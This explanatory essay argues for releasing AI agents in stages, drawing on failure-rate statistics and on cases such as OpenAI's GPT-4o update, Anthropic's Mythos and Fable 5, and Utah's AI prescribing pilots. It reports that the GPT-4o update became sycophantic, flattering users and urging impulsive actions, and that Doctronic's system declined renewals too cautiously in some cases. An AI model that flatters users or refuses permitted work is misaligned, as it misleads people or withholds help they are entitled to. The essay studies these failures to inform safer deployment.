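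An agent that has completed 30,000 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 10,000 (3/30,000, the approximate 95% upper confidence limit). A surgeon with that failure rate who did 200 operations a year would expect one failure every 50 years, which is longer than most careers. The agent, used a billion times a day, could fail 100,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion test runs without a failure, 100,000 times as many as it has done.

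But the upper limit is not a prediction, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that reusing it in later forecasts or decisions can backfire. For example, a new operation that has gone well all 20 times could still have a death rate of up to 14%. A hospital that compared this figure with an old operation's known 5% rate would reject the new one, although nothing has gone wrong with it. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from everything already known about the risk and update it with the clean record.

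If the developer initially treated every failure rate as equally likely, its average estimate after 30,000 runs without a failure would be about 1 in 30,000, or 33,000 failures a day. Another common neutral starting assumption would halve that estimate. Other evidence, such as the record of a similar agent already in use, could lower it much further. Without such evidence, every reasonable calculation gives far too many failures for a launch to everyone.

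### Failures that happen together

Copies of the same agent share every flaw, so whatever confuses one may confuse them all, whereas a surgeon's mistake in Leeds doesn't make another surgeon's mistake in Madrid more likely. At a billion runs a day, an average of 1 failure in 10,000 runs could mean 100,000 scattered failures every day, or 27 years without a failure followed by one day on which every run fails. That day might come, for instance, if a bank redesigned its payment page overnight and every agent then read the account number from the wrong box. If the developer's 30,000 test runs all succeeded but took place in a single week, they are evidence against scattered daily failures but hardly any evidence against a day on which every run fails.

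The agents could also do damage together even when each one acts sensibly, and testing them one at a time would not reveal this. If 10 million of them read the same rumour about a bank and each moved $1,000 out, the bank would lose $10 billion in deposits in an afternoon.

Wide release exposes people who never chose the product. A developer testing the agent with 5,000 volunteers could ask them to warn the people they write to. Once the agent has 200 million users, nearly everyone with an email address will eventually get a message or an invoice query from it, and they can't realistically opt out.

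A wide release also attracts attackers. If only 1 user in 100,000 looks for weaknesses, a launch to 200 million people brings 2,000 attackers, and any of them can post a successful trick for the others to copy. The potential reward for attackers grows too. A forged invoice that fools 1 agent in 1,000 would defraud about 5 of the trial volunteers, for at most $100 each per day. Without that cap, it could defraud 200,000 users of the full release of $4,000 each, a total of $800 million. Criminals will work much harder for that amount, so the rate of successful fraud will probably be higher after launch than in a small trial.

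Developer testing can't fully make up for this scale of use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the company still thought somebody would probably find one eventually.

Finally, if everyone gets the agent in the same week, nobody is left to compare them with. If payment fraud rose by 3% over the following year, it would be hard to tell whether the agent caused the rise or criminals had got better tools. Surgeons needed a trial that assigned some women to the older operation to learn that keyhole surgery for cervical cancer increased deaths. The developer could keep a comparison group by making a randomly chosen tenth of the people who sign up wait three months. For harms that spread to non-users, it would be better to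 launch in some randomly chosen regions before others.

Medicine has six conditions for using a treatment before its trials are complete. Even a small release of the agent fails the first, that there is no good alternative. A launch to 200 million people also fails the second, that few patients receive the treatment. Users can consent, if they are given more than a box to tick, but their correspondents can't. Review by others is no harder than for a small release and costs much less per person. Recording results is easier than in surgery because the agent can log every payment, but the developer owns the logs and outsiders would need access to them. The last condition, an early move to formal study, becomes much harder to meet once there is no comparison group, so the developer should start the study before the launch.

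### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after the update did well in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions.

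OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update in a comparison trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model thought it felt "slightly off". None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update on the basis of those results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

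A larger trial would probably not have helped. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial relied on the same kind of rating, along with users' preferences and how they used the product. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training rewards it and it then counts as a success in the trial. The rule of three does not help here because it applies only to failures that somebody counts.

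OpenAI withdrew the new version quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. But people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than OpenAI had realised, and restoring the old version couldn't undo the advice they had already received.

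OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions, and to consider trying some updates on volunteers first. Both changes are sensible, but trying updates on volunteers would help only if OpenAI looked for bad behaviour that volunteers enjoy. The agent's developer should be careful about this too, because users may love an agent that never asks them questions and not notice the problem until it pays a forged invoice.

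### Does wide use find faults faster?

Companies can correctly reply that real use reveals faults that no test would find, and that more use reveals them sooner. If each user uses the agent five times a day, a fault that appears once in 10 million uses would take 200 days, on average, to appear among 10,000 users. Among 200 million users, it would appear about every 14 minutes. OpenAI makes a milder version of this argument, saying that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone.

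But more people also suffer from the fault before anyone fixes it. If the agent's developer had taken three days to notice the problem and withdraw the product, roughly as long as OpenAI took, about 300 users would have been affected. Developers can find common faults with far fewer than 200 million users. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses would show up about five times on the first day among 10,000 users.

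Wide release also spreads the benefits, which people miss while they wait. In the earlier example of when a test is worth its delay, each user lost one cent per day of delay. At that rate, a gradual launch over three weeks, with the number of users rising each week, would cost about $35 million. In that example, the agent also had a 2% chance of a flaw that would cost users $10 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. The gradual launch would be worth its delay if it prevented a little under a fifth of that loss. It would probably prevent much more if the flaw caused visible losses from the first day.

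### How a staged release works

Suppose the developer first releases the agent to 10,000 people for a week, and each person uses it five times a day. That makes 350,000 uses. The 30,000 test runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 10,000, so the developer should expect at most about 35 failures.

If there are none, the new limit is 3/350,000, or about 1 in 117,000. The developer could then move to a stage a hundred times as large, with a million users and 35 million uses in a week, and expect at most 300 failures. It can repeat the calculation for each stage:

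| Week | Users | Uses that week | Clean record beforehand | Most failures to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 350,000 | 30,000 test runs | 35 |
| 2 | 1 million | 35 million | 350,000 uses | 300 |
| 3 | 100 million | 3.5 billion | 35 million uses | 300 |
| 4 | 200 million | 7 billion | 3.5 billion uses | 6 |

If the developer had launched to everyone in week 1, the limit for that week would have been 700,000 failures. The limit for any stage is three times the ratio of its uses to the failure-free uses before it. A developer that wants no more than about 30 failures in a stage should therefore let uses grow only tenfold at a time. The size of each increase matters more than the size of the first group.

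The stages are also good at catching faults too rare for testing to find. If the agent fails once in 10 million uses, the first week would almost certainly be clean. The second week would bring three or four failures on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. The developer would then learn of the fault after it had hurt a handful of people, whereas a full launch would hurt about 100 a day.

A single failure need not end the rollout. One failure in 350,000 uses raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/350,000, so the million-user stage could produce up to 470 failures instead of 300. The developer might accept that if it can refund each loss, or it might add fewer users. It should decide before the first week how many failures would stop the next increase, because by the end of the week it will have booked advertising and will be strongly tempted to explain the failures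 away.

#### What the calculation assumes

The numbers in the table hold only if the next group resembles the last one. Early volunteers are often good with computers and may notice a strange payment sooner than most people. The developer also has to keep the same version throughout, since an update in week 3 would leave it with little evidence about the product it is about to give 100 million more people. The numbers also depend on attackers being equally active at every stage, which is unlikely when the reward for an attack grows so much with the number of users.

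The developer must also learn of failures within the week. If users check their bank statements once a month, the developer could release the agent to 200 million people before the first complaint arrives. A longer first stage would have little downside, because few people have the agent by then but nearly all the later decisions depend on what happens to them. The uses also need to be roughly independent, because three weeks without failures prove very little if all the agents would fail together on the day a bank redesigns its website.

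Staged release does not work for catastrophic harms. A developer can refund thirty-five unwanted payments of $4,000, which total $140,000. If the failure is an epidemic, the first one is already the disaster that the stages were supposed to prevent, so there is no acceptable number to expect in week 1.

An early release stage without incidents is also very weak evidence about rare, malicious users. Suppose 1 person in 10 million would use a model to attempt mass murder. A stage with 10,000 users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including such a person, so it will almost certainly go well. The full release to 200 million users would include about 20. For dangers like this, the developer needs to focus more on who gets the model than on how many people get it.

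### Switching a model off

A staged release also assumes that the developer can return to an earlier stage. It usually can if the model is hosted, meaning that people use it through the developer's own service. The order to suspend Fable 5, a model that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced the same day that it was removing access for every customer. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day.

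Withdrawing a widely used capability can also harm many users at once. If 200 million people let an agent pay their rent, switching it off for 18 days would leave many of them behind on rent. A developer should test shutting its product down as well as running it, for example by checking that the agent gives users a list of payments due in the next month.

Once a developer releases a downloadable model, it can't go back to an earlier stage of the release. It can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. It also doesn't see how people use the copies on their own computers, so it can't count failures, and the last column of the table above would contain only guesses. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can still learn from a staged release if it offers the model as a hosted service first, but publishing the weights is then a final step with no upper limit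 on users.

### Claude Mythos and Utah's prescriptions

Two releases in 2026 show very different ways to stage a release. Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos for what they could do with it, while Utah is testing AI prescribing on small numbers of ordinary patients.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners for April's restricted release of Mythos Preview, including Apple and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first time the company had published such an account without offering the model for sale.

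By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Checking, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access once they met security requirements. Many were in areas such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it restricted access to give defenders a head start.

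On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. Only a week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the new safeguards passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had deliberately made them too cautious at first. Anthropic may have finished work that was nearly done, but an outsider can't tell what changed in that week. The arrangement is still in place. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the current version, while the public gets the same underlying model with safeguards as Fable 5.2.

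Starting with about 50 partners was a good way to handle a dangerous ability, but it didn't produce the evidence a staged release normally does. Initial users such as Apple's security engineers were never likely to use the model for attacks, so even two months without misuse among the partners would be almost no evidence about misuse by the public. The case for releasing Fable 5 rested on the new safeguards and the attempts to break them.

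Utah's approach is closer to the calculation above. The state's AI office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time so that it can test a product under supervision. The office's first prescribing pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since made the first stage stricter, so that it covers 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

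A newer pilot goes further, because the AI chooses the treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's system can prescribe acne creams to adults. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients and check those for the next 500 afterwards. Even if the first 100 went perfectly, by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or 15 failures among the next 500. That rate is tolerable for creams from a short approved list but would not be for heart medicine.

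The company can't decide for itself to move to the next stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must not have missed a single "hard stop", a case it is required to block or pass to a doctor. The next stage can't begin until the targets are met, so the burden of proof is on the company. A severe adverse event brings back full review by doctors. The office also says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This is the right exception, because staged release doesn't work for catastrophic harms.

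| | Claude Mythos | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| First users | About 50 organisations chosen for security work | 100 adult patients |
| Protection at first | Vetted users | Doctors approve every prescription |
| Needed for wider access | Safeguards that Anthropic considers strong enough | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Who decides | Anthropic | State officials |

Doctronic's early results show why the first stage is useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor thought most of the rest were fine. When the AI declined to renew, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time. The doctors worked for Doctronic, which weakens the evidence, though the state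 has started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began.

Even a careful pilot can upset the people who should be reviewing it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the Doctronic agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because a doctor was still checking every renewal. They had a good point, and they could make it because the small first stage allowed the pilot to continue during the dispute. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. Federal law might still be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

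An AI developer could copy Utah's conditions for moving to the next stage, but not its review by doctors, for an agent used a billion times a day. If a person needed one minute to approve each use, the developer would need about 2 million full-time reviewers. Full human review is practical for the first few thousand users, but automatic limits and random checks have to replace it well before the launch to everyone.

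### Duties that depend on reach

Most laws on frontier models use computing power to decide which models they cover, although a modest model with 200 million users may do more harm than a powerful one with 200. The EU now also considers the number of users. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria for the European Commission to consider when deciding whether a model below the usual computing threshold poses systemic risk. One is the model's reach in the European market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no figure.

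These criteria could cover a small model behind the hypothetical agent, whereas a computing threshold would miss it. But if a developer launches to 200 million people in one day, it has no users to count the day before, so the Commission could count them only after they already had the agent.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, deals with this better because it bases what a company must do before its next launch on how many users its service already has. The strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Providers of these services must assess their risks every year and before introducing any new function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

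TikTok was the first company affected by this. In April 2024, it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission suspected that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk before the launch. It opened formal proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August, it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission closed the case without ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law.

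The Commission acted quickly, and its threat worked without a fine. But it acted after the launch, because the law requires an assessment but not approval. The damage stayed small because the rewards were available in only two countries. Two weeks of exposure would have been a much bigger problem if the rewards had launched to every user in Europe on the same day.

The invented agent would probably escape this duty too, because the law defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public, and the agent works in private inboxes and bank accounts. A similar rule for AI could depend on how many people a developer plans to reach. For example, a developer that planned to give an untested function to more than a million people within a month might first have to submit a plan for releasing it in stages, including the number of failures that would halt each stage. The agent's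 developer would then have to explain why 200 million people need it on the same day, when a staged release could reach all of them by the fourth week.
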